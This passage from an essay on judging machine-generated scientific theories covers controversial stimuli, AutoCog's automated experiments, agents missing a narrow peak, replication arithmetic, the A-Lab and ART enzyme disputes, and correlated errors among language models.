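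When people cannot read the theories they are testing, they also find it harder to judge how many rivals they have overlooked. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of data, and people may not notice that the candidates are all variations on one idea. Suppose a tester gives each of the two networks a 10% chance of being broadly correct about how compounds kill the bacterium, and leaves 80% for theories that nobody has proposed. The bacteria die, which had a probability of 90% if the first network is correct, 2% if the second is, and perhaps 50% if an unknown theory is. The first network is now 45 times as probable as the second, but its probability has risen only from 10% to about 18%, so it is still probably wrong even though it predicted the result better than its rival.

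### Images on which two networks disagree

A crucial experiment requires a case on which the theories disagree, which can be difficult to find when both are accurate. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, introduced a way to create such cases. To find out which of several image-recognition networks best matches human vision, they had a computer design images on which the networks would disagree.

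For an image x and two networks A and B, the simplest version of their score is

score = min{p_A(y_a|x), p_B(y_b|x)}

Here p_A(y_a|x) is the probability that network A gives to the image belonging to class y_a, and p_B(y_b|x) is the probability that network B gives to class y_b. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only if both probabilities are high. Suppose y_a is a 7 and y_b is a 3. If A gives a 7 a probability of 0.95 and B gives a 3 a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.90. If both networks give a 7 a probability close to 1, B's probability for a 3 is close to zero, and so is the score.

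This version assumes that a network cannot be confident of two digits at once. The networks in the study could, so the researchers also required A to reject the 3 and B to reject the 7:

score = min{p_A(y_a|x), 1 − p_A(y_b|x), p_B(y_b|x), 1 − p_B(y_a|x)}

The computer makes a controversial image as follows:

1. It starts with random noise, like the picture on an untuned television.
2. It works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score.
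3. It changes the whole image slightly in the direction that raises the score most.
4. It repeats this until the score stops rising. One image took 373 steps.

The researchers kept only images that scored at least 0.75. Sometimes none did, which can happen when two networks have the same boundary between two digits. For the digits, they estimated the effect of each change numerically, so the method needs only the networks' outputs, though access to the weights makes the calculation faster.

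Any such image will count against at least one of the networks. If people see a 7, B is wrong about human vision. If they see a 3, A is wrong, and if they see no digit, both are wrong.

### The digit experiment

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits. They selected 20 controversial images for each of the 36 possible pairs of models, which made 720, and added 100 ordinary images of digits. Thirty people looked at all 820 and rated how likely each digit was to be present. The researchers calculated how closely each model's probabilities matched each person's ratings.

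The best model was Analysis by Synthesis. It learns what images of each digit tend to look like, and classifies a new image by finding the digit most likely to produce it. Most of the other models learn only to assign labels to images. When the researchers generated images to make two ordinary label-assigning networks disagree, the images usually looked meaningless to people, although one network confidently classified each image as one digit and the other as a different digit. When one of the pair was Analysis by Synthesis, people could usually see the digit that this model assigned to the image.

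On the 100 ordinary images, the label-assigning models matched people better than Analysis by Synthesis did, so testing only on ordinary digits would have produced a different ranking.

The experiment is good evidence that Analysis by Synthesis is closer to human vision than the other eight models on unusual images, but weaker evidence that human vision works in the same way, because a correct model should have done best on both kinds of image. The average of other people's ratings also predicted each person's ratings better than any model did, so all nine models were missing something. The researchers tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

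A second experiment tested seven models on small colour photographs of things such as cats and horses. The best overall was again a model that had learned about the distribution of images as well as their labels. On the controversial images alone, however, its lead over two networks trained to resist misleading images was not statistically significant. A simple model that had come second on digits came last, so the method is easier to generalise than the ranking it produced.

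The statisticians George Box and William Hill published a formula in 1967 for choosing measurements where theories disagree. AI systems also used this principle before 2020. King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s and chose experiments to discriminate among hypotheses written in logic. In 2020, Golan and colleagues showed how to apply the principle to large networks by creating the test cases from scratch. Since then, researchers have built systems that design and run entire experiments to distinguish between two theories, then write a replacement for the theory that does worse.

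### AutoCog

One such system is AutoCog, which Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used to study how people make choices. Participants saw two fictitious products, each rated by several experts, and chose the one they thought was better. They also saw how accurate each expert was. Psychologists have three standard theories of such choices:

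- People follow the most accurate expert whose ratings of the two products differ ("take the best").
- People count how many experts favour each product ("tallying").
- People add up the ratings after multiplying each by the expert's accuracy ("weighted additive").

Every theory in AutoCog has a description in words and a short computer program that predicts choices. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro does all the reasoning, in a cycle that starts with two competing theories:

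1. One agent argues for each theory. It proposes an experiment in which its own theory should do better, and a statistic for measuring the difference.
2. AutoCog simulates both theories on the proposed experiment. It accepts the experiment if the two would give clearly different results with 25 participants. If several attempts fail, it uses the last one anyway.
3. It recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments.
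4. Another agent compares the theories with the results and decides which one to revise or replace.
5. AutoCog writes a new version and tests it against all the experiments so far, including those from earlier cycles.

A run had five cycles, and so ten experiments and 250 participants.

Before testing people, the researchers checked whether AutoCog could identify a strategy that they had programmed into simulated participants. Some of the strategies were odd, such as repeating the previous choice or picking the worse product. AutoCog found the repeating strategy in all three attempts and the worse-product strategy in two of three. When the researchers replaced its experiments with random ones, it never found either, although it still found "take the best" every time. Three attempts are very few, but the comparison suggests that choosing experiments to distinguish between the theories helps,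 especially when the true strategy is unusual.

In the first run with people, each expert's rating was 0 or 1. AutoCog arrived at the theory that people exaggerate or flatten the differences between experts' accuracies, to a degree that varies from person to person. This theory also predicted choices in an older study better than any of the three standard theories.

In another run, ratings could take more than two values, and AutoCog started with "take the best" and tallying. It discarded both within two cycles. One of its two final theories was that ratings have diminishing returns. Its central idea is roughly

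value of a product = sum over experts of accuracy × (rating + s)^a

where a is less than 1 and s is a small adjustment that keeps the curve from being too steep near zero. If a is 0.5 and s is 0, raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the value before weighting, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24. People would therefore care more about a one-point difference between bad ratings than between good ones.

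### The preregistered test of diminishing returns

Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered three hypotheses and tested them on new participants. The first was that people would choose as the new theory predicts when it disagrees with each of the three standard theories. The second was that a one-point advantage would matter more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. For instance, if four equally accurate experts rate one product 1, 4, 2 and 2 and another 0, 5, 2 and 2, the totals are the same, but the new theory predicts that people will prefer the first product. The third was that the same differences between products would influence choices less if all the ratings were higher.

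| Hypothesis | Participants | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New theory predicts better than weighted additive | 50 | matched about 63% of choices | 0.49 |
| New theory predicts better than tallying | 50 | matched about 68% of choices | 0.80 |
| New theory predicts better than "take the best" | 50 | matched about 63% of choices | 0.56 |
| Advantage matters more at the bottom of the scale | 100 | people preferred it in 58% of choices | 0.42 |
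| Differences matter less when all ratings are higher | 100 | target choices fell from 77.4% to 74.5% | 0.18 |

The effect size is the average effect divided by how much it varied between people. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

The first four results support the theory fairly strongly, but the last one is weak. The difference was 2.9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.3 to 6.1) included zero. The p-value was 0.036 only because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That was legitimate, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.07. The theory may still be right about this, since it predicted the direction of the difference and not its size, but that also made the prediction easier to pass.

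The study also left out the most important rival, AutoCog's other final theory, in which people treat each rating as either good enough or not and add up the accuracies of the experts whose ratings are good enough. Across the ten experiments in the run, this threshold theory and the diminishing-returns theory both had an average squared error of 0.018, or a typical error of about 13 percentage points in predicting the share of people who choose a product. Jagadish and colleagues preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the pairs, against 20% for diminishing returns. This is a reasonable basis for choosing which theory to pursue, but it does not refute the threshold theory.

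A threshold could explain some of the preregistered results too. Someone who considers any rating above zero good enough would prefer ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2 to 0, 5, 2 and 2, as diminishing returns predicts. A better crucial experiment would raise one rating a point at a time. Each person's choices should change abruptly at one point on the scale if people use thresholds, and gradually if they have diminishing returns.

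Jagadish and colleagues call the result a new fact about how people decide, but note that it resembles prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk in which people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger. Gemini's training data certainly included descriptions of prospect theory, so the result is better evidence for diminishing returns than for AutoCog's originality.

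### Words and code

AutoCog checks that each program runs and how well it predicts, but Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that it does not check whether the program matches the theory stated in words. An experiment could therefore confirm a program that differs from the stated theory. Testing the theory requires a further auxiliary assumption, that the program translates it faithfully, just as testing Theorizer's laws requires assuming that the predictions a language model wrote out for them are faithful.

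Results from simulated participants suggest that the worry is realistic, since a program can evidently predict choices very accurately with a mechanism somewhat different from the true one. When the choices contained no added noise, AutoCog's best theories predicted them almost perfectly. But when a language model compared the mechanisms of all the final theories with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means the same decision rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant, the average was only about 0.70.

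Researchers can deal with this fairly easily when the program is short, by reading it. They can't read a large network, so they should treat the network itself as the theory that passed the test and any description of it in words as a separate hypothesis, with its own predictions to check.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Choosing experiments on which the candidates disagree has a serious weakness, because the candidates may all make the same mistake, and the tester would then have no reason to test for it. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) built a task to show this. Two AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find an equation for a quantity that depended on two of three adjustable inputs. As one of these two inputs increased from 0 to 10, the quantity fell smoothly, except for a tall, narrow peak that covered 7% of the range.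 The agents started with four measurements, all of which missed the peak.

The agents had 12 rounds. In each they could propose up to three equations and choose two new conditions to measure. They also saw a ranking of their earlier equations by the Bayesian information criterion:

score = misfit + k ln N

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of measurements, and a lower score is better. Describing a peak takes three more parameters, for its height, position and width. With the eight measurements available at the start (four conditions, each measured twice), these add 3 ln 8, or about 6.2, to the score. If no measurement has touched the peak, they do almost nothing to reduce the misfit, so the ranking favours equations without one.

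Those simpler equations made nearly the same predictions in the region that contained the peak. They differed mostly near zero, where the smooth curve is steepest. In one run, GPT-6.1-Sol's best three equations differed at zero by up to 2.9 times the measurement noise, but in the peak region by no more than 0.75 times. An agent that chose to measure where the equations disagreed most would therefore keep measuring near zero.

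| Method of choosing measurements | Trials that entered the peak region | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 (59%) | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 of 32 |
| Random choice | 82% expected | – |
| Always halving the widest gap | 32 of 32 | – |

If the 24 measurements are chosen at random, each has a 93% chance of missing the region, so the chance that at least one lands in it is 1 − 0.93²⁴, or about 82%.

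GPT-6.1-Sol's typical measurement was at a point where its equations disagreed by 92% of the maximum possible, compared with 48% for Sonnet 5.5. Even the maximum disagreement was usually smaller than the noise in one measurement, so most of GPT-6.1-Sol's experiments could barely distinguish the equations.

Disagreement does not fully explain where the agents measured, because both chose whole numbers for about four-fifths of their measurements. Sonnet 5.5 entered 19 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that fell between two whole numbers. The two agents also differ in many ways besides how closely they follow disagreement, so comparing them cannot prove that this habit caused the difference. But the positions of the disagreements are strong evidence for Cang's explanation. Before either agent had measured the peak, its leading equations disagreed most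 inside the peak region in at most 2% of rounds.

### Looking where the candidates agree

Every candidate theory may be wrong, so Shah and Kartik propose that an AI scientist should refuse to pick a winner when even the best candidate fits the data badly. They tried this with three standard models of how a drug moves through the body. When they simulated three mechanisms that none of the models allowed, their system at first picked a model each time, then withdrew its choice as more measurements came in. It kept its choice in a control case where one of the models was nearly right. The best model's own uncertainty estimate did not show that the model was wrong. The test is small, and its result depends on the limit set for a bad fit. With a limit of 0.25 the system withdrew its choice for all three mechanisms, but with 0.35 it would have kept a wrong model for each.

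The option to reject every candidate would not have helped GPT-6.1-Sol. Its smooth curves could fit nearly all its measurements because it had hardly ever measured the peak. A bad fit can show that every candidate is wrong only after someone has taken a measurement where they all fail.

Cang's remedy is that an agent should first spread its measurements across the widest gaps, whether or not its theories disagree there, and then concentrate on any area where it finds something unexpected. In a larger set of 64 trials with Sonnet 5.5, the agent measured in the peak region in 32. It found the right equation in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions there, but in none of the 17 in which it measured only one. The search also has to start early, because when the first strong sign of the peak came in the last three rounds, the agent never had time to work out its shape.

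Cang did not run agents with this two-stage strategy. Filling gaps also becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. The method of halving gaps succeeded every time partly because it was given the input that had the peak. If a peak covered 7% of the range of each of three inputs, it would occupy about 0.03% of the possible conditions, and 24 random measurements would have less than a 1% chance of finding it. Testers would then have to use what they know about the phenomenon to choose which gaps to explore.

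## Replication by others

Cang gave the agents two measurements of each starting condition. The second measurement helped them allow for noise, but it could not reveal a peak elsewhere. Replication in general has this limit, because it catches only errors that can come out differently the second time.

### Three kinds of replication

Scientists use the word "replication" for three activities. In a reanalysis, someone else works through the original data again. In a repeat experiment, another laboratory follows the same procedure with new samples. The third activity is reaching the same finding with a different method or kind of data.

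| | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | What testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | miscalculation, unreliable software, a baseline that is too easy | contaminated samples, a faulty instrument | the raw data |
| Repeat experiment | chance, a bad batch, a faulty instrument | a flaw in the procedure itself | the full procedure |
| Separate route | a flaw in the original procedure | errors in anything the two routes share | a record of what each route used |

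Testers can do all of this without access to the reasoning behind the theory. Nusrat and Nusrat showed that random genes often did as well as the ones KOSMOS picked, without needing to know how it chose them.

Opacity causes more trouble when a repeat experiment fails. Suppose a network predicts that a compound kills a bacterium, one laboratory confirms it, and another, working at a slightly higher temperature, does not. With a readable theory, the laboratories might be able to work out whether temperature matters. With an opaque one, they have to find out by exchanging samples and changing one condition at a time. If the network accepts temperature as an input, they can also run it at the second laboratory's temperature to see whether it predicts the failure. Retraining the network from a new random start would not help, because that repeats only the training, not the experiment.

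It is hard to establish that a second route to a result is really separate from the first. Testers don't have to follow the reasoning in either, but they do have to know which data, instruments and earlier findings each relied on.

### What a second test adds

In the example of 1,000 machine-generated hypotheses, 57.5 were expected to pass the first test, and only 14% of those were true. Suppose another laboratory tests the ones that passed, with new samples and the same error rates:

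| | Passed the first test | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 8 | 6.4 |
| False hypotheses | 49.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 57.5 | 8.9 |
| Share true | 14% | 72% |

The second test is no better than the first, but a hypothesis that passes it is more likely to be true, because the odds against each hypothesis beforehand are about 6 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. It also takes little work, since the laboratory has to test fewer than 60 hypotheses. However, it wrongly rejects an average of 1.6 of the eight true ones.

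This calculation assumes that a false hypothesis that was lucky once is no likelier than any other to be lucky again. That assumption often fails. Suppose the hypotheses are about compounds that kill a bacterium, and both laboratories count living bacteria with a dye that glows inside them. A compound that bleaches the dye will make the bacteria look dead in both laboratories. If s is the share of the first test's false passes that came from bleaching, then

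P(a false hypothesis passes again) = s + (1 − s) × 0.05

Even a small s does a lot of damage:

| Share of false passes due to the dye | Likelihood ratio of a second pass | Share true after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 72% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 47% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 35% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 20% |

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. If the dye caused 10% of the false passes, a third laboratory using it would raise the share of true hypotheses from 47% to only about 50%. If the third laboratory instead spread the bacteria on plates and counted the colonies, the share would rise to about 93%. When testers suspect a shared flaw, they should therefore try a different method before repeating the same one.

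### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over replicating an AI system's results concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted. The researchers had chosen the targets using large-scale calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind that predicted which compounds should be stable. The A-Lab's software planned the experiments, robots carried them out, and the software interpreted the results.

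To identify a powder, the A-Lab used X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers and n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks, and software can look for the crystal structure that fits the pattern best. The method is fast, but it can mislead. As Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, explains, an unfamiliar pattern may come from a new material or from two crystal structures mixed together.

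In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues, who had not worked on the A-Lab, examined each of its reported products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that software could not yet fit diffraction patterns reliably without human help. They also objected that the calculations behind the targets gave every element its own positions in the crystal. In real powders, two metals often share the same positions at random, and this disordered version is frequently a known compound. A program that checks only for the ordered version may report that compound as new.

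The A-Lab team replied in an *Author Correction*, which Helix dates to January 2026. Szymanski and colleagues say that readers misinterpreted their claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, because most readers would have taken "novel" in the ordinary sense. The corrected title replaces "novel" with "inorganic".

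The team defended most of the identifications. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Reviewers for *Nature* checked the new analysis. If that compound also comes off the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). Helix describes the result as a 12% rate of misattribution, presumably five out of 41, but this overstates what the team conceded, because an inconclusive identification may still be correct and the team dropped the fifth compound over the training-data mistake.

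The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. It does less to settle the argument about identification, because the same team reexamined the same X-ray patterns, and a closer look won't help if a pattern can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. A second laboratory could catch a contaminated furnace by remaking the powders, but with X-rays alone it might face the same ambiguity. Neutron diffraction would be a more informative check. X-rays scatter from electrons, so they barely distinguish metals whose atoms have similar numbers of electrons, whereas neutrons scatter from nuclei and can often tell such metals apart.

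### When a system judges its own results

The A-Lab's software both planned experiments and interpreted their results, which can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a laboratory tries up to ten recipes for each compound, stopping when its software reports success. If the software wrongly detects the compound in 3% of failed samples, the laboratory will report success for about 26% of the compounds it cannot make (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Running the laboratory for longer would produce more reports of success with the same fault. The false successes would also distort the software's choice of which recipes to try next.

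The remedy is to have someone else judge a random sample of the results. Suppose outside chemists check 20 reported successes by a reliable method and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 14% or more, they would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. They could also add decoys to the samples, such as a mixture of two known powders whose diffraction pattern resembles a target's, and count how often the software reports the target. Neither check requires understanding the software. The A-Lab's critics could reanalyse its results because the team had published its diffraction data, which they could not have done with a company that published only a list of successes.

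### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A 2026 dispute concerned whether two groups had reached the same finding independently. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system in viral DNA. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote up 20 for people to read.

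One of the 20 came from jumbo phages, which are unusually large. A partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, lie near the gene for the enzyme. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the laboratory work that Anthropic's scientists did next. When a phage infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats appeared as separate RNA molecules, which suggests that they have some use. The researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they do not know what the system does for the phage.

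Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), he told *The New York Times* that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team called them "jumbotrons" but had published nothing. It had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. In an Anadolu news agency interview carried in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that Claude could open the team's Google Drive files and Slack messages, and that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, which he called "essentially the same finding".

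Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models, but he does not accuse the company of deliberate copying and says he cannot show that Claude drew on his work. He thinks it more plausible that human experts guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. He points out that they had given Claude a narrow question and a data set that specialists had already prepared.

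Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team could not see them. It also said that its scientists had contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes a search "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" and Claude wrote and ran the code.

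Other biologists questioned how new the finding was. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes said that many in the field knew about these systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is what the system does.

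The dispute remained open at the end of October. Anthropic had posted a preprint on 11 October, and its announcement, last modified on 28 October, still described the function as unknown. Mestre's team had not published by mid-October, so outsiders could not compare the two sets of results.

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out the most direct kinds of leak. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to confirm it, but Yoon and colleagues offer some indirect support. They report that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they traced this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could therefore have found the pattern without prior knowledge of it. But the transcripts can't rule out some influence from earlier knowledge, because they don't record everything that affects a model's choices.

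A simple test is to ask the same model, without DNA data or web access, what lies beside these enzymes in jumbo phages. If it described the partner gene and the 200-letter repeats, that would be strong evidence of a leak, just as naming PECAM1 after its deletion was evidence of recall. Failure to describe them would be weaker evidence against a leak, because a model may be influenced by information it cannot readily state. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team began sharing its work with Claude.

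### When two discoveries count as two pieces of evidence

People sometimes say that two discoveries are independent if neither group knew of the other. For a tester, a better definition is that the first report would make the second no more likely if the claim were false:

P(second report | first report, claim false) = P(second report | claim false)

The same must hold if the claim is true. Two good groups will tend to agree about a true claim because they are studying the same thing, and this does not make their reports less independent. Agreement is damaging when it would occur even if the claim were false.

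Suppose each of two groups has a 90% chance of reporting a pattern if it is real and a 5% chance if it is not. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and two independent reports have a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324. If there is a 20% chance that the second group copied the first, the second report's ratio falls to (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 3.8, and the combined ratio falls to about 69. If the second group certainly copied, the combined ratio is 18, the same as for one report.

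Groups that have never communicated can also make the same mistake. Biologists usually reconstruct long DNA sequences from short fragments, and repeats are easy to get wrong because fragments from different copies look alike. If such an error had put a false row of repeats into a public database, both groups could have found it there, and their agreement would be a reanalysis of the same data. Mestre's team also used Claude for scientific analysis, so a mistake that Claude tends to make could have appeared in both studies. Anthropic's measurement of RNA during an infection protects against a database error better than Mestre's agreement does, because it did not depend on the database alone.

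If the two groups made the discovery separately, their agreement gives some further reason to think that the repeats are real and worth studying, but not that ART can edit genes, which neither group has shown. As with the phage-satellite hypothesis, a match with unpublished work might also be evidence of what the AI system can do, but only if the work did not leak and the human scientists did not steer the system towards the answer. Who deserves credit does not affect whether the repeats are real, because they would exist even if Claude had learned of them from Mestre's files.

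Human groups can use dated notebooks and correspondence to support a claim of independence. For an AI system, the equivalent is a record of its training data, its instructions and every file it opened. Mestre has asked AI companies to separate what a model reads while working from what they train it on, and to let researchers audit which connected services an agent can reach. With such records, outsiders could judge whether two findings were independent even if they could not follow the system's reasoning.

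## Agreement among independently trained models

Two companies can train AI systems without sharing any files, yet both systems may have learned from the same papers and databases. Even if records of their training data showed that neither system copied the other, the two could still make the same mistakes.

### The argument from agreement

When several models arrive at the same theory, it is tempting to conclude that the theory is true. The argument has three premises:

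1. Several models, trained separately, have arrived at the same theory.
2. They would be quite likely to do this if the theory were true.
3. They would be very unlikely to do it if the theory were false.

Together these give a high likelihood ratio, so the theory is probably true unless it was very improbable to begin with.

A tester can check the first premise by comparing the models' outputs, though two networks that make the same predictions may not contain the same theory. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks all predicted familiar orbits well, but some seemed to fit ellipses and others to calculate forces. The second premise is plausible if the models have done well on similar problems. Most of the problems are with the third premise.

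Suppose three models each have a 90% chance of arriving at a theory if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. If their errors are independent, all three will arrive at it with probability 0.9³ (73%) if it is true and 0.1³ (0.1%) if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 729, which would raise the theory's probability from 1% to 88%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the theory is false, something the models share will lead all of them to it anyway. They might have learned from the same faulty data set, or have a design that favours a certain kind of formula. The probability that they agree on the false theory rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 14. In general, if c is the chance that a shared cause leads all the models to the theory when it is false, then

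P(all agree, if the theory is false) ≥ c

The probability that they agree if the theory is true cannot be more than 1, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/c

The number of models does not appear in this limit, so a thousand models can't get past it any more than three can.

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability for a theory that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
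| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 20% | 5 | 5% |

Detailed agreement has the same limit. If three models produce the same constant to six digits, the match is not luck, but a shared data set could explain it as well as a law of nature could.

### The intersection of independent lies

Scientists relied on agreement among models long before machine learning. Every model in ecology leaves something out and is therefore false in some respect. But the biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that if several models leave out different things and still give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one omission. For example, three quite different models all implied that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*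 (2024) quotes Levins's description of this method as finding truth at "the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins did not mean the method to guarantee the truth.

Philosophers call the method robustness analysis. In 1981 William Wimsatt extended it to measurements and experiments, and warned that agreement can be misleading when the models share an assumption. One of his examples was group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps groups survive even though it harms the individuals that have it. Several mathematical models gave the same result, that group selection would hardly ever matter. The biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models shared assumptions that made group selection look weak. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool, which removes most of the differences between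 groups.

*Grounds for trust* (2019) explains that robustness analysis has two steps. Researchers first check whether a varied set of models gives the same result, and then look inside the models for the structure that produces it. Wade found the shared assumptions through the second step. Testers can usually do only the first step when the models are opaque.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, questioned whether agreement among models is evidence that a result is true. If scientists know that one of the models is true, then a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything except what the models have in common. The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied that scientists usually have evidence that a modelling framework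 represents the kind of system they are studying reasonably well.

Weisberg's reply works only where that evidence exists. For an opaque model, it has to come from outside tests, such as AlphaFold 2's results in CASP. Agreement among models that have never passed such a test is weak evidence. Mizrahi, who would not let opaque systems justify conclusions at all, would presumably also reject conclusions based on agreement among several of them.

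Climate science is the best-known field in which philosophers have examined agreement among models. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered three things agreement might show: that a prediction is likely to be true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their evidence for it is more secure. The first would follow if the set of models very probably included at least one that was right about the question, and the second if the models were much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one. Parker found that scientists could not establish any of the three for the climate models of the time. The predictions could still have been true, and scientists could still have had other evidence for them.

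Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that the fault lies in the questions rather than the models, because agreement reliably indicates support only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. Suppose five networks agree that a compound affects a bacterium. The compound could be killing it, slowing its growth or speeding it up, so the agreement does not favour any of the three. Testers should therefore check whether the models agree on something incompatible with a serious rival theory. The limit of 1/c still applies when the hypotheses are exclusive, because several models can choose the wrong one for the same reason.

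### The effective number of models

Researchers can measure how much models' errors overlap if they have cases with known answers. The usual summary is the effective number of models, which is the number of fully independent models that would be as informative as the actual set.

Suppose each model's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the two always err together. If someone averages the outputs of n models, the variance of the error is

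σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent models would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
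| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 between them provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 1.3.

The effective number is an average over many cases, so it can hide a small group of cases where all the models fail together. If ten models each err independently on 10% of ordinary compounds, but are all wrong about one rare family that makes up 1% of the total, the correlation of their errors is only about 0.08 and the effective number is 5.7. Someone who relied on that figure would be badly misled about the rare family, where the models' agreement is no evidence that they are right.

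### Mistakes that language models share

Most of the measurements come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

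Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. People who treat separately named products as independent sources may therefore be counting the same source twice.

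*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

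Kohli's figures probably exaggerate the problem for questions of fact. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared mistakes may just be minority opinions.

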